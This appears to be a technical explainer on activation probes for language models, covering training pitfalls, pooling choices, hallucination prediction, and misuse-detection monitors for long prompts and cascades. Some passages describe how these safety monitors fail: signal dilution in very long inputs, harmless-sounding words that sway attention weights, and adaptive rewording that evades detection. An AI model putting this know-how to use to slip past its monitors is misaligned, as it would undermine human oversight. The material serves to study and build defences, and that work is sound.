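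Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero during training, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize its training cases. Memorization is a real risk when the training set is small. Kramár and colleagues, for example, had 3,175 training prompts, fewer than the 4,096 weights of a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B. In an attention probe, weight decay also shrinks the query, which moves the pooling towards a plain average.

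The researcher chooses the regularization strength by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the training set into five parts. For each strength, the researcher trains the probe on four parts and scores it on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring, and averages the five scores. The researcher does not use the test set to choose the strength.

Bad training settings can make a state look undecodable. Boppana and colleagues trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 with several learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The best probe predicted the final letter with 88% accuracy at a rate of 0.001, 79% at 0.0001, and 25.5% at 0.00001, which is no better than guessing. Testing only the smallest rate could have suggested that the activations didn't contain the answer. Probes also failed on most layers of a smaller, 14-billion-weight model, and the researchers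 suspect the cause was unstable training rather than a lack of information.

The best training settings also depend on the type of probe. EleutherAI got better results training mean probes with LBFGS than with AdamW. LBFGS is an optimizer that uses an estimate of the loss's curvature. If researchers train every probe with the settings that suit their new design, the simpler probes may look worse than they are.

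### Thresholds and random seeds

A probe that triggers an action also needs a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on a validation set, separate from the training and test sets. They minimized a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks. False alarms get the larger weight because attacks are rare in ordinary use. A threshold with 0.2% false alarms and 20% missed attacks has a weighted error of (50 × 0.002 + 5 × 0.2)/55 = 0.020. A lower threshold with 2% false alarms and 8% missed attacks has a weighted error of 0.025, so the first threshold is better by this measure even though it misses more than twice as many attacks.

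They deliberately drew their validation and test sets from different sources. For example, the ordinary prompts were all about coding in the test set but unrelated to it in the validation set. This is a harder test than a random split, and closer to real use. The test loss also included other kinds of cases, such as harmless questions about computer security, where false alarms had a weight of 2.

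Results also vary with the random seed, which determines the probe's starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each architecture with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the test loss by an average of 0.008 across architectures. Two architectures accounted for most of that gain, so the median reduction was only 0.003.

The choice of architecture mattered more. The best one reached a test loss of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for the linear mean probe. This slightly overstates the gap, because the 0.025 comes from a seed chosen on validation data, and the lowest loss at a median seed was 0.027. Training settings may also explain part of the remaining difference. On a separate group of public datasets, the linear probe of Kramár and colleagues had a median AUROC of 0.814, while the logistic regression of Kantamneni and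 colleagues, also a linear probe, reached 0.944. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to settings tuned for much larger probes. They don't say whether the same problem raised the linear probe's loss in the cyberattack comparison, but it seems likely.

### Signs of a misleading score

Leakage occurs when test cases, or close variants of them, are also in the training set. A typical sign is a high test score that falls sharply on cases from a new source. Kramár and colleagues built 2,147 long prompts by hiding short attack requests in large amounts of code. The requests in 1,711 of these prompts were also in the training set, so they kept only the other 436 for testing.

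Training on prefixes makes leakage easy. Suppose each response is cut into five prefixes, and all the prefixes are then divided at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. Almost every test prefix will have another prefix of the same response in the training set (the chance is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%). The probe can then do well by recognizing the question and recalling the letter. To avoid this, all prefixes of all responses to the same question have to go into the same set.

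A probe can use length as a shortcut whenever length correlates with the label. A model may reason for longer about questions it gets wrong, so a probe for errors could just measure length. Padding can reveal length even to a probe that averages over positions. Salehmohamed and colleagues padded answers shorter than 96 tokens with zeros. If a probe averages over all 96 positions, the average for a 24-token answer is a quarter of what it would be without the padding.

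Padding can also affect attention probes. An all-zero vector gets an attention score of 0, so if the 24 real tokens also score 0, the 72 padded positions get 75% of the weight. EleutherAI's code takes a mask that marks the real tokens, so that padding gets no weight. To check for the length shortcut, a researcher can train a classifier on the number of tokens alone. If it scores nearly as well as the probe, or if the probe does much worse when all test cases have similar lengths, the probe is probably relying on length.

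Choosing the layer on test data also inflates the score. A report probably has this problem if it gives the best layer's test accuracy without mentioning a validation set. Suppose probes on 30 layers all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests them on 528 questions. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. If the sampling errors were independent, the best of the 30 would score about 83.6% on average. In practice, probes on neighbouring layers get many of the same questions wrong, so the inflation is smaller.

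Boppana and colleagues report test accuracy at the best layer and don't describe a separate validation set for choosing that layer, so the 88% they report for their attention probe may be slightly too high. An error this small could not explain the gap between it and the linear probe, which reached 32% at its own best layer, but it could matter a lot when comparing two probes that differ by one or two points.

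Choosing among seeds leaves even more room for this mistake. For one architecture that Kramár and colleagues tested, the seed chosen on validation data had a test loss of 0.035, while the lowest test loss among the 100 seeds was 0.018. Choosing the seed by test loss would have roughly halved the reported loss, but at least part of that improvement would probably not have held on new data.

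## When learned weighting beats averaging or the last token

An attention probe with a position slope can reproduce both a mean probe and a last-token probe, so in principle it can always match the better of the two. But it has to learn its weights from limited examples, and it sometimes performs worse than a simpler rule. Its potential advantage depends on how many positions carry the evidence.

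Suppose that k of the n positions in an input have a value of 1 when the label is positive, that all other values are 0, and that every position also has independent noise with standard deviation σ. In a positive case, the mean of the n values rises by k/n, and its noise is σ/√n. Averaging only the k informative positions gives a rise of 1, with noise σ/√k. The ratios of signal to noise are

$$\text{mean: } \frac{k}{\sigma\sqrt{n}},\qquad \text{informative positions only: } \frac{\sqrt{k}}{\sigma},\qquad \text{last token, if informative: } \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

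Perfect weighting therefore beats the mean by a factor of √(n/k). With 100 tokens, the factor is 5 if four are informative and 1 (no gain) if all are. An informative last token beats the mean when k is below √n, which is 10 for 100 tokens. These ratios are a rough guide, because noise in real activations is not independent and a trained query finds the informative positions only approximately.

### When the mean wins and when the last token wins

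EleutherAI compared these readouts on activations from three layers each of Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, two small language models from Google. One group of datasets, MOSAIC, has eleven text-classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic and recognizing jailbreak prompts. The other group, Neurons in a Haystack, comes from a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues.

| Comparison | MOSAIC | Neurons in a Haystack |
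|---|---|---|
| Mean or last token | mean usually better | last token usually better |
| One attention head or mean | mixed | attention better |
| Eight attention heads or mean | attention mostly better | not reported |
| Eight attention heads or last token | not reported | mixed |

A text's topic usually shows in many of its words, which may be why the mean did well on MOSAIC. More heads helped there, and going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes are mostly comparable to whichever of the two simple probes is better for a dataset, which is useful if nobody knows in advance which one that is.

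The mean probe's optimizer also affected the ranking. The eight-head probe beat mean probes trained with AdamW on every MOSAIC dataset, but it lost to those trained with LBFGS on a minority of the datasets. The mixed results against last-token probes also suggest a training problem. In 500 steps, the attention probe may not have reached a position slope large enough to imitate a last-token probe.

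McKenzie and colleagues compared six readouts for detecting high-stakes conversations. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and requests to use software tools. The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, with small differences between them, while the last-token probe consistently did poorly. The researchers suggest that the whole conversation often matters for judging the stakes. If so, k in the formula is close to n, and learned weights add little.

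They also tried the maximum over single tokens and the maximum over averages of 40 neighbouring tokens. These performed nearly as well as the best probes on one dataset of doctor-patient conversations, perhaps because specific words indicated the stakes. A maximum makes sense when one passage is enough to determine the label, but it ignores the rest of the text.

The attention probe had the highest average AUROC on the development datasets, but the softmax probe was slightly ahead on the test datasets, where the attention probe averaged 0.916. These differences are so small that the order of the two probes means little. The amount of training data had a clearer effect. The mean probe did best with few examples, and the other two needed more to match it. Having more weights can't fully explain why they needed more data, because a softmax probe has no more weights than a mean probe.

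Learned weights can also go wrong in ways that a plain average can't. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the attention probe's value for the word "jammer" strongly indicated high stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes. A mean probe would have weighted these words equally. This could matter for a misuse monitor, because users can easily add harmless-sounding words to a request.

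The best readout can also change with depth, so a comparison at one layer may not hold at another. Zeng and colleagues tested several fixed readouts on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, to predict whether its answers were correct. At layer 4, the mean over text tokens reached an AUROC of 0.673 and the last token 0.642. At layer 24, the last token reached 0.820 and the mean over text tokens 0.764. The last token overtook the mean over text tokens at layer 16, presumably because attention had gathered more information there by then. These figures come from a single training run per setting, but the gap at layer 24 is large.

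### Questions about images

Zeng and colleagues wanted to use such predictions for routing. A small model answers a question about an image, a probe estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and the system sends the question to a larger model if the estimate is too low. They compared attention and last-token probes on three small models and five benchmarks. Each probe passed its vector to the same kind of small neural network.

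The attention probe had the higher AUROC in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The difference averaged 2.5 points (a point is 0.01) and ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 5.2. At layer 24, the mean over all tokens scored 9.1 points below the last token, so the gain came from choosing which tokens to weigh rather than simply including more of them.

Zeng and colleagues then replaced each image with a written caption. On A-OKVQA, a benchmark of questions that require both an image and general knowledge, attention improved the AUROC by 2.1 points with images but by less than 0.1 with captions. One plausible reason is that an image adds many tokens that are irrelevant to the question, while a caption already omits much of what is irrelevant. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the model answered 79% of questions correctly with images and 69% with captions, which changes the labels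 too.

The advantage also shrank on unfamiliar data. Zeng and colleagues trained probes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four of the benchmarks and tested them on the fifth. Attention probes beat last-token probes by an average of 0.6 points, compared with 1.9 points when training and test questions came from the same benchmark. Some of what the query learns therefore seems specific to a dataset.

### Predicting errors before the model answers

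A probe can estimate the risk of a false answer from the prompt alone, before the model writes anything. A system could then look up more information or decline to answer. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) compared linear and attention probes for this purpose, and also changed the labels.

The usual label is either "correct" or "incorrect" and is based on a single answer. The model generates that answer by always picking the most probable next token. Suppose a model gives the right year for a bridge's opening in 40% of random samples and spreads the other 60% over many wrong years. The right year may still be its most probable answer, so the usual label would be "correct" even though most of the samples are wrong.

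Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead sampled ten answers from the model for each training question and used the share of wrong answers as the label, which they call a soft target. If six of the ten answers are wrong, the target is 0.6, and the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the probe predicts a risk of 0.6. The share of wrong answers is an unbiased estimate of the model's error rate on that question. At a true rate of 0.6, its standard error with ten samples is about 0.15. After training, the probe needs only the activations of the prompt.

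They tested five models with roughly 2 to 9 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The questions came from SQuAD and Natural Questions, where the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, and from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts. The linear probe used the plain average of the prompt's activations. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the five models.

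| Dataset | Linear, yes-or-no labels | Attention, yes-or-no labels | Attention, soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.629 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Natural Questions | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.729 |
| HotpotQA | 0.577 | 0.622 | 0.650 |

With yes-or-no labels, the attention probe beat the linear probe in 14 of 15 cases, by 8.6 points on average. Soft targets added another 2.7 points. Miftakhova and Zaytsev report a maximum gain of 23.1 points over linear probing, but the largest difference in their main results is 21.5 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD. Of that, 3.2 points come from soft targets and 18.3 from switching from the linear to the attention probe.

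Better weighting may not account for all of the 18.3 points. The linear probe used the model's last layer, but when Miftakhova and Zaytsev compared depths, attention probes usually did best at intermediate layers. If the attention probes in the main comparison used intermediate layers, some of the gain comes from the choice of layer. Miftakhova and Zaytsev also didn't test a last-token probe, so the results don't show whether the end of the prompt would have been enough.

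The evidence for soft targets is more direct, because the same type of probe used both kinds of label. On HotpotQA, sampling ten answers per question instead of three also raised the AUROC, from 0.525 to 0.583 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.575 to 0.591 for Llama-2-7B. The benefit depends on judging each answer correctly. Replacing the share of wrong answers with the answers' average distance in meaning from the reference lowered the AUROC on SQuAD from 0.795 to 0.547. An answer can be close in meaning to the reference and still be wrong, for instance if it gives the wrong year.

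For two of the models, the reported HotpotQA scores are identical to the last digit whether the probes were trained on soft targets or yes-or-no labels. That would be an odd coincidence, so these scores call for caution.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev write that attention loses its advantage when the answer is a single token, as in multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Their results only partly support this. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, attention scored exactly 0.500 for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 0.639 for the linear probe. A probe that gives every question the same risk scores exactly 0.500, so this result may be a training failure. For Qwen2.5-7B, attention scored 0.744 and the linear probe scored 0.692. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, attention beat the linear probe for all four models tested, by between 2 and 22 points.

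Soft targets did badly on MMLU-Pro, where they reduced the attention probe's AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.744 to 0.570. They are worth trying for open questions with short answers, but these results give no reason to use them for multiple choice.

### Comparing pretrained image models

Computer vision researchers measure the quality of a pretrained model by how accurately a probe trained on it recognizes objects. Many of these models divide an image into square patches and compute a vector for each, as a language model does for tokens. The usual linear probe uses either the average of these vectors or an extra vector, called the class token, that represents the whole image.

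Probing only the class token can underrate a model that encodes most of its information in the patch tokens. MAE (masked autoencoder), for example, learns by reconstructing hidden patches from visible ones, a task that doesn't require it to collect the information about an object in one place. DINO, by contrast, learns to give different crops of an image similar overall summaries, so its class token is already useful.

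Suppose a bird covers 20 of an image's 196 patches. Along some direction, each bird patch has a value of 1, while the average of the other 176 varies between −0.2 and 0.2 depending on the scenery. The bird patches then add 0.10 to the overall mean, but differences in scenery can change it by up to 0.36. If a query scores each bird patch 4 higher than the rest, the bird patches get 86% of the weight. They then add 0.86 to the output, and differences in scenery can change it by only up to 0.06.

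Attentive probing, the name for this method in vision, replaces the average with such learned weights. Psomas and colleagues (2025), in *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*, compared it with linear probing on 15 pretrained models. Their own version has several queries, and each query's weighted average fills a different part of the vector that goes to the classifier. These are some of their accuracies on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of images:

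| Model | What it learned to do | Linear probe | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | reconstruct hidden patches | 67.7% | 75.6% |
| SimMIM | reconstruct hidden patches | 51.5% | 65.1% |
| DiT | generate images by removing noise | 32.7% | 57.0% |
| BYOL | match summaries of whole images | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| DINO | match summaries of whole images | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2 | match summaries and predict patches | 83.2% | 84.0% |

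The models trained on patches or on generation gained 8 to 24 points, and the others less than one. MAE went from 6.6 points behind BYOL with linear probes to half a point ahead with attentive ones. Fine-tuning, which retrains the whole model rather than just a classifier, also puts MAE ahead of BYOL, 83.6% to 77.7%. But fine-tuning puts MAE slightly ahead of DINO too, while attentive probing leaves it 2.2 points behind. Attentive probing therefore corrects only part of MAE's disadvantage under linear probing.

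The gains were even larger in the middle of the network. At layer 6 of MAE's 12 layers, the linear probe reached 45.8% and the attentive probe 69.6%. Much of the information about objects is therefore already available at layer 6, but a researcher who used only linear probes would conclude that most of it appears in the second half of the network.

Researchers may report scores for both averaging and learned weighting on the same model. For instance, *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) uses a linear probe on averaged patches and an attentive probe whose weights come from a small two-layer network.

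### Better positions or a bigger probe

An attention probe might do better because it learns to find the few positions where the signal sits, or merely because its extra weights let it fit more complicated patterns. The vision results mainly support the first explanation. For the mid-sized MAE model in the table, a probe on the plain average of the patches reached 66.7%. Adding a single learned query raised this to 71.7%, with only about 770 weights on top of the probe's 769,000. Replacing the query with a three-layer network added another 1.2 million weights but only 1.1 points.

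Psomas and colleagues also built an attentive probe with just over 200,000 weights, about a quarter as many as the linear probe. It reached 70.3%, compared with 67.7% for the linear probe, so the number of weights alone can't explain the difference.

In a further test, they replaced the weights of one query at a time in trained probes with a uniform average. Accuracy fell most for queries that focused on the object. This is consistent with the object's positions carrying the signal, but part of the drop comes from the test itself, since a uniform average changes a focused query more than one that was already spread out.

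For questions about images, the evidence is more mixed. Zeng and colleagues took a probe that reads only the last token and enlarged it from about 1 million weights to 30 million. On three benchmarks, the enlarged probe came within 0.3 points of the attention probe. The last token therefore contained enough information for nearly the same score, so the attention probe's gain doesn't prove that other positions held information the last token lacked. But the attention probe achieved that gain by adding only one query vector to the smaller network, so pooling may have put the information into a form that a small classifier could use.

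EleutherAI's results with several heads fit both explanations, because each extra head can weight different positions but also adds parameters. EleutherAI didn't test a mean or last-token probe of the same size, which would have helped separate the two. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, the mean probe did nearly as well as the attention probe, so there is little advantage to explain.

### Choosing a readout

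For inputs of ordinary length, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. Train a mean probe and a last-token probe first. Choose the layer, optimizer and regularization for each on validation data. The mean is the better guess if the label depends on the text as a whole, and the last token if the prompt ends with the question that the label is about.
2. With few labelled examples, keep the better of these two. A learned query needs more data before it pays off.
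3. With more data, add an attention probe if the evidence probably occupies a small part of the input whose location varies, as in an image or a long chain of reasoning. Also add one if the two simple probes do about equally well. Try several heads, since one head often wasn't enough in EleutherAI's tests.
4. Keep the attention probe only if its advantage is larger than the differences between random seeds and persists on data from a new source.
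5. Before concluding that the information sits at particular positions, train a larger network on the last token alone. If it does as well as the attention probe, the last token already contained enough information for that score.

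## Reading long inputs in which few tokens matter

The weights of an attention head add up to 1, so each token added to a text reduces the weight on the others. This makes little difference over a few hundred tokens, but some models accept a million tokens at once, and the label may depend on a single sentence among them.

### How length dilutes a signal

Suppose one telling token has an attention score of 6 and N other tokens all have a score of 0. Since e⁶ is about 403, the telling token's weight is

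$$a = \frac{403}{403 + N}$$

If the one relevant token has a value of 5 and an attention weight of a, and every other token has a value of −1, the probe's output is 5a − (1 − a), or 6a − 1.

| Other tokens (N) | Weight of the telling token | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.67 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | −0.77 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | −0.98 |

The output turns negative at about 2,000 other tokens. At 100,000, it is about −0.98, while a text without the telling token gives −1. A threshold between these values could in principle separate the two texts, but the average value of ordinary tokens differs from text to text, and a variation of 0.03 is enough to hide the signal.

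Training on short texts does little to prevent this, because with 200 other tokens the output already corresponds to a probability of 95%, and a higher attention score would reduce the loss only slightly. The telling token would need a score of 13.7 to get half the weight among 900,000 other tokens. If the telling passage is longer, its total weight grows only in proportion to its length. Fifty telling tokens with a score of 6 would together get 2.2% of the weight in such a text.

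Language models have a similar problem. *LongGuard* (2026) examines six models that serve as safety filters, and measures how much attention an unsafe passage receives from the position that produces the decision. The passage received less attention as the surrounding text grew. When the researchers repeated the passage to prevent dilution, it received more attention at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so length alone wasn't the cause. If the same happens in the model that a probe monitors, a last-token probe may not solve the problem, because the last activation could contain little of the evidence.

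### Testing probes on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues measured how badly length affects probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes used activations from the model's middle layer. Their 3,175 training examples were 1,928 short attack prompts (under 10,000 tokens), 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

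The researchers made long harmless prompts from ordinary coding questions. They had Gemini recall related code from GitHub, then put this code before or after each question. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers built long attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last block of code.

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the plain attention probe missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones, while the linear mean probe missed 13.69% and 99.13%. The attention probe flagged none of the 812 long harmless prompts, and its many misses are what one would expect from dilution. These results contradict the authors' claim that softmax weighting makes attention probes flag too much in long contexts.

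An attention probe that was also trained on long prompts missed only 1.34% of long attacks. The softmax formula can therefore work at this length if training makes the differences between scores large enough. However, training required 22 times the resources.

The 1.34% miss rate may not be exactly comparable with the other results. All the other miss rates for long attacks correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 231, but 1.34% doesn't, so this probe probably had a different test set. With 231 prompts, each missed attack changes the rate by 0.43 percentage points, so small differences between probes mean little.

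### Taking the maximum

One remedy that needs no long training prompts is to drop the attention weights. In the probe that Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, each head keeps only the largest value anywhere in the text, and the probe adds up the results:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\,(v_h\cdot y_j)$$

Here, y_j is the activation at position j after the small MLP. In the example above, the output is now 5 regardless of N.

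The drawback is that longer texts have more chances to cause a false alarm. Suppose each ordinary token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a misleadingly high value. About 0.02% of 200-token texts would contain such a token, compared with 59% of 900,000-token texts.

MultiMax missed 0.4% of long attacks. It flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.3% of short harmless prompts. If one long prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the probe would flag about 776 harmless prompts for every attack. A version with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts, perhaps because each extra head adds another maximum.

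Training the probe with the maximum also matters. When the researchers trained a probe with ordinary attention and switched to the maximum only for testing, it flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts. This is probably because training hardly penalizes an attention probe for giving a harmless token a high value if the token's attention score is low. The maximum ignores attention scores, so those values count in full.

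Averaging neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum should reduce the effect of isolated peaks. One earlier design keeps a moving average of a linear probe's scores and always gives the newest token half the weight. The last three tokens together have 87.5% of the weight, so the average smooths very little. This probe flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts.

### Attention within short windows

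McKenzie and colleagues had already taken the maximum over plain averages of neighbouring tokens. Kramár and colleagues replaced the plain average with attention. For one head, the calculation has three steps:

1. Compute an attention score s_j and a value v_j for every token, as in an ordinary attention probe.
2. For each position t, take the ten tokens ending at t and average their values with softmax weights computed from those ten tokens alone.
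3. Take the largest of these averages.

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{s_j}\,v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{s_j}},\qquad A = \max_t\,\bar v_t$$

In the example, the telling token now shares attention weight with nine other tokens instead of 100,000. It gets 403/412, or 98%, of the weight in its window, so the output is 4.87 whatever the input's length. According to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), this design keeps the focus on neighbouring tokens, while the weights within each window still depend on the activations.

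The attention scores also filter out some false alarms. Suppose a harmless token has a value of 5 but an attention score of 0, the same as its neighbours' scores. MultiMax would output 5. In a window, the token gets only a tenth of the weight, so the weighted average is −0.4. A harmless token with both a high value and a high score can still trigger the probe.

The table compares the main designs. "Long-trained" marks the attention probe that also trained on long prompts.

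| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, long-trained | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Windowed attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

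Windowed attention missed more long attacks than MultiMax but raised less than a sixth as many false alarms. Different thresholds don't seem to explain the whole advantage. When the researchers repeated the evaluation with less weight on missed attacks, MultiMax flagged 3.33% of long harmless prompts and missed 3.90% of long attacks. Both rates are still higher than windowed attention's in the table, though the difference in misses is only two prompts.

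Windowed attention missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 35.91% for plain attention. A ten-token window is plausibly enough to recognize an attack that develops over several turns because each activation can already contain information from earlier turns.

Windowed attention also performs almost as well as plain attention on more ordinary data. On public datasets where training and test examples came from the same source, its median AUROC was 0.979, compared with 0.983 for plain attention. Plain attention is therefore a reasonable choice if the probe will be used on inputs about as long as those it was trained on.

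Kramár and colleagues also searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs. An early one was MultiMax with a learned weight for each head. The last one used both the maximum and the minimum over positions, and it missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. They trained it on short prompts, but the search used some long prompts to score candidates, so its success on long inputs is less surprising than that of windowed attention.

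### Passing uncertain prompts to a language model

In a cascade, a probe scores every prompt and a language model checks only the uncertain ones. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if it is above an upper one. It sends the rest to the language model.

The cascade can do better than either part alone only if the probe's score indicates where the probe is likely wrong. Kramár and colleagues report a weighted test error of 2.64% for windowed attention and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending a random 8% of prompts to Flash would give an error of about 2.59%. Sending the 8% on which the probe is least certain can reduce the error much further, because Flash then corrects a larger share of the probe's mistakes.

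The researchers found that such a cascade had a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. They report the share of prompts sent to Flash at the best setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The improvement is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals of most settings overlap. The intervals for probes reflect variation between random seeds, while those for language models reflect the limited number of test prompts. The researchers also produced the curve of cost against error by trying many thresholds on the test data, so the lowest error on it is probably slightly too low.

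Flash worked better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage at every cost level. But size does seem to help among the smaller models. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.41% of long attacks, compared with 11.37% of short ones.

The paper's overall errors match its published rates for individual test sets only if missed attacks have a weight of 2, although the paper gives the weight as 5. With a weight of 5, the errors would be about 4.2% for windowed attention, 7.3% for plain attention and 3.1% for Flash, so the order stays the same. In the results table, Flash and Pro both have lower errors than any probe, although the paper claims in places that its best probe outperforms all the language models it tested.

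A cascade doesn't solve dilution. In the example with 100,000 tokens, a plain attention probe gives an attack almost the same score as a harmless prompt. That score falls outside the range treated as uncertain, so the cascade never sends the prompt to the language model. The first stage therefore needs a probe that works on long inputs, even if it raises more false alarms, because the language model can correct those. All these methods remained vulnerable to adaptive attacks, in which an attacker rewrites a request to avoid detection.

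The second stage can also be another probe. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a probe that starts with a linear score and adds higher-order terms only when the result is still uncertain. On Gemma 3 27B, it often performed as well as the version that always computes every term, while using only slightly more weights than a linear probe.

### Probes in deployed systems

Other AI companies use similar arrangements. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an earlier version, a small language model screened all conversations and accounted for about 77% of the system's cost. A linear probe later replaced it. Training averages scores over a window of 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one misleadingly high score can't easily trigger the probe. In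 use, a moving average replaces the window because it requires storing only one number.

The researchers ran the new system on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, in a trial where its decisions didn't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a language-model classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The system used about one-fortieth of the computation that a language-model classifier would need to check all traffic.

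For the cases it checks, the system combines both scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of language-model classifiers were more correlated with each other than with the probe's scores, so combining the probe with a classifier improved detection more than combining two classifiers.

By July 2026, Anthropic was using the same kind of cascade against cyber misuse of Claude Opus 5. According to the model's system card, a probe screens all traffic, a trained language-model classifier checks whatever the probe flags, and the decision to block a conversation depends on both. The company weighted the training data towards longer agentic tasks because these can enable widespread abuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6's safeguards to detect cyber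 abuse.

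## Reading all layers and positions together

Training a probe on a single layer requires finding a good layer first, and the best one differs between models. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) trained a separate logistic regression for each layer at each of six positions (the first three and last three tokens of the answer) to predict whether a model's answer was correct. On questions about film roles, the best combination for Mistral-7B was layer 14 and the first token. In Llama-3-8B, the signal was also strongest in the middle layers, but at the end of the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was strongest in the last layers. The probes for these two models scored about 7 AUROC points lower at Mistral's best layer and position than at their own.

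Researchers can use validation data to choose the best single layer to probe. A cross-layer probe, which takes several layers as input, is therefore worth the extra computation only if the layers together provide more information than the best layer alone.

### Why a state might show as a pattern over depth

Suppose one direction of the activation at layer 12 holds the sum of the question's difficulty, which ranges from −3 to 3, and an error signal, which is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. At layer 20, the same direction holds only the difficulty. A probe on layer 20 can't recover the error signal from this direction, and a probe on layer 12 has to detect a shift of 1 when difficulty alone can change the value by up to 6. But a probe that reads both layers can subtract the layer 20 value from the layer 12 value, which gives exactly the error signal.

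It is unclear how often real networks store information like this. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, looked for hallucinations (false or unsupported answers) in two models' responses to four question sets. At nine middle layers, they recorded the largest value that each entry of the activation reached anywhere in an answer. Adding a summary of how the activations differed from one layer to the next changed the AUROC by −0.5 to +0.7 points. The differences alone did nearly as well as the full method, so they carry information about errors, but it is mostly information that the largest values already provide.

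Reading several layers could also help by averaging out noise. Averaging the outputs of five probes with independent errors would reduce the noise by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The reduction is smaller for probes on neighbouring layers, because their activations in the residual stream are similar and so their errors are correlated.

### Designs for combining layers

The simplest cross-layer design trains a linear probe on each layer and averages the outputs. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, call their version LayerMix. It scores every layer by cross-validation on the training data, keeps the set S of the K best layers, with K = 5 by default, and computes

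$$f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell \in S} f_\ell\left(x^{(\ell)}\right)$$

where x^(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ and f_ℓ is that layer's probe. Because each probe trains separately, this design can't find the subtraction in the example. The probe on layer 20 has nothing to learn there. A single linear probe on both activations joined end to end could learn weights of 1 and −1, but for all 32 layers of a model like Llama-7B it would need 131,072 weights.

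Self-attention over layers is another way to learn such comparisons. CLAP (cross-layer attention probing), which Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, introduced, works as follows:

1. Take the activations of all layers at the last token of the response.
2. Multiply each by the same learned matrix, which shortens it from 4,096 numbers to 128.
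3. Put an additional learned vector, the classification vector, in front of this sequence.
4. Run a small transformer with one or two layers over the sequence, so that information from every layer can reach the classification vector.
5. Apply a linear classifier to the resulting classification vector.

For Llama-7B, the two-layer version has about 1.1 million weights. CLAP uses only one position at a time, so it could also run after every new token and produce a curve of scores.

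Bar-Shalom and colleagues' probe, ACT-ViT, also uses many positions, and treats the grid of layers and tokens as an image. Each pixel is one layer at one token, and has the thousands of entries of that activation in place of red, green and blue values. With 50 layers, 512 tokens and 4,096 entries, one response takes about 0.2 GB, so ACT-ViT first reduces the grid to 8 layers by 100 positions, keeping only the largest value of each entry among neighbouring pixels. A linear map then shortens the activations, and a vision transformer, a network that applies self-attention to patches of an image, processes the result.

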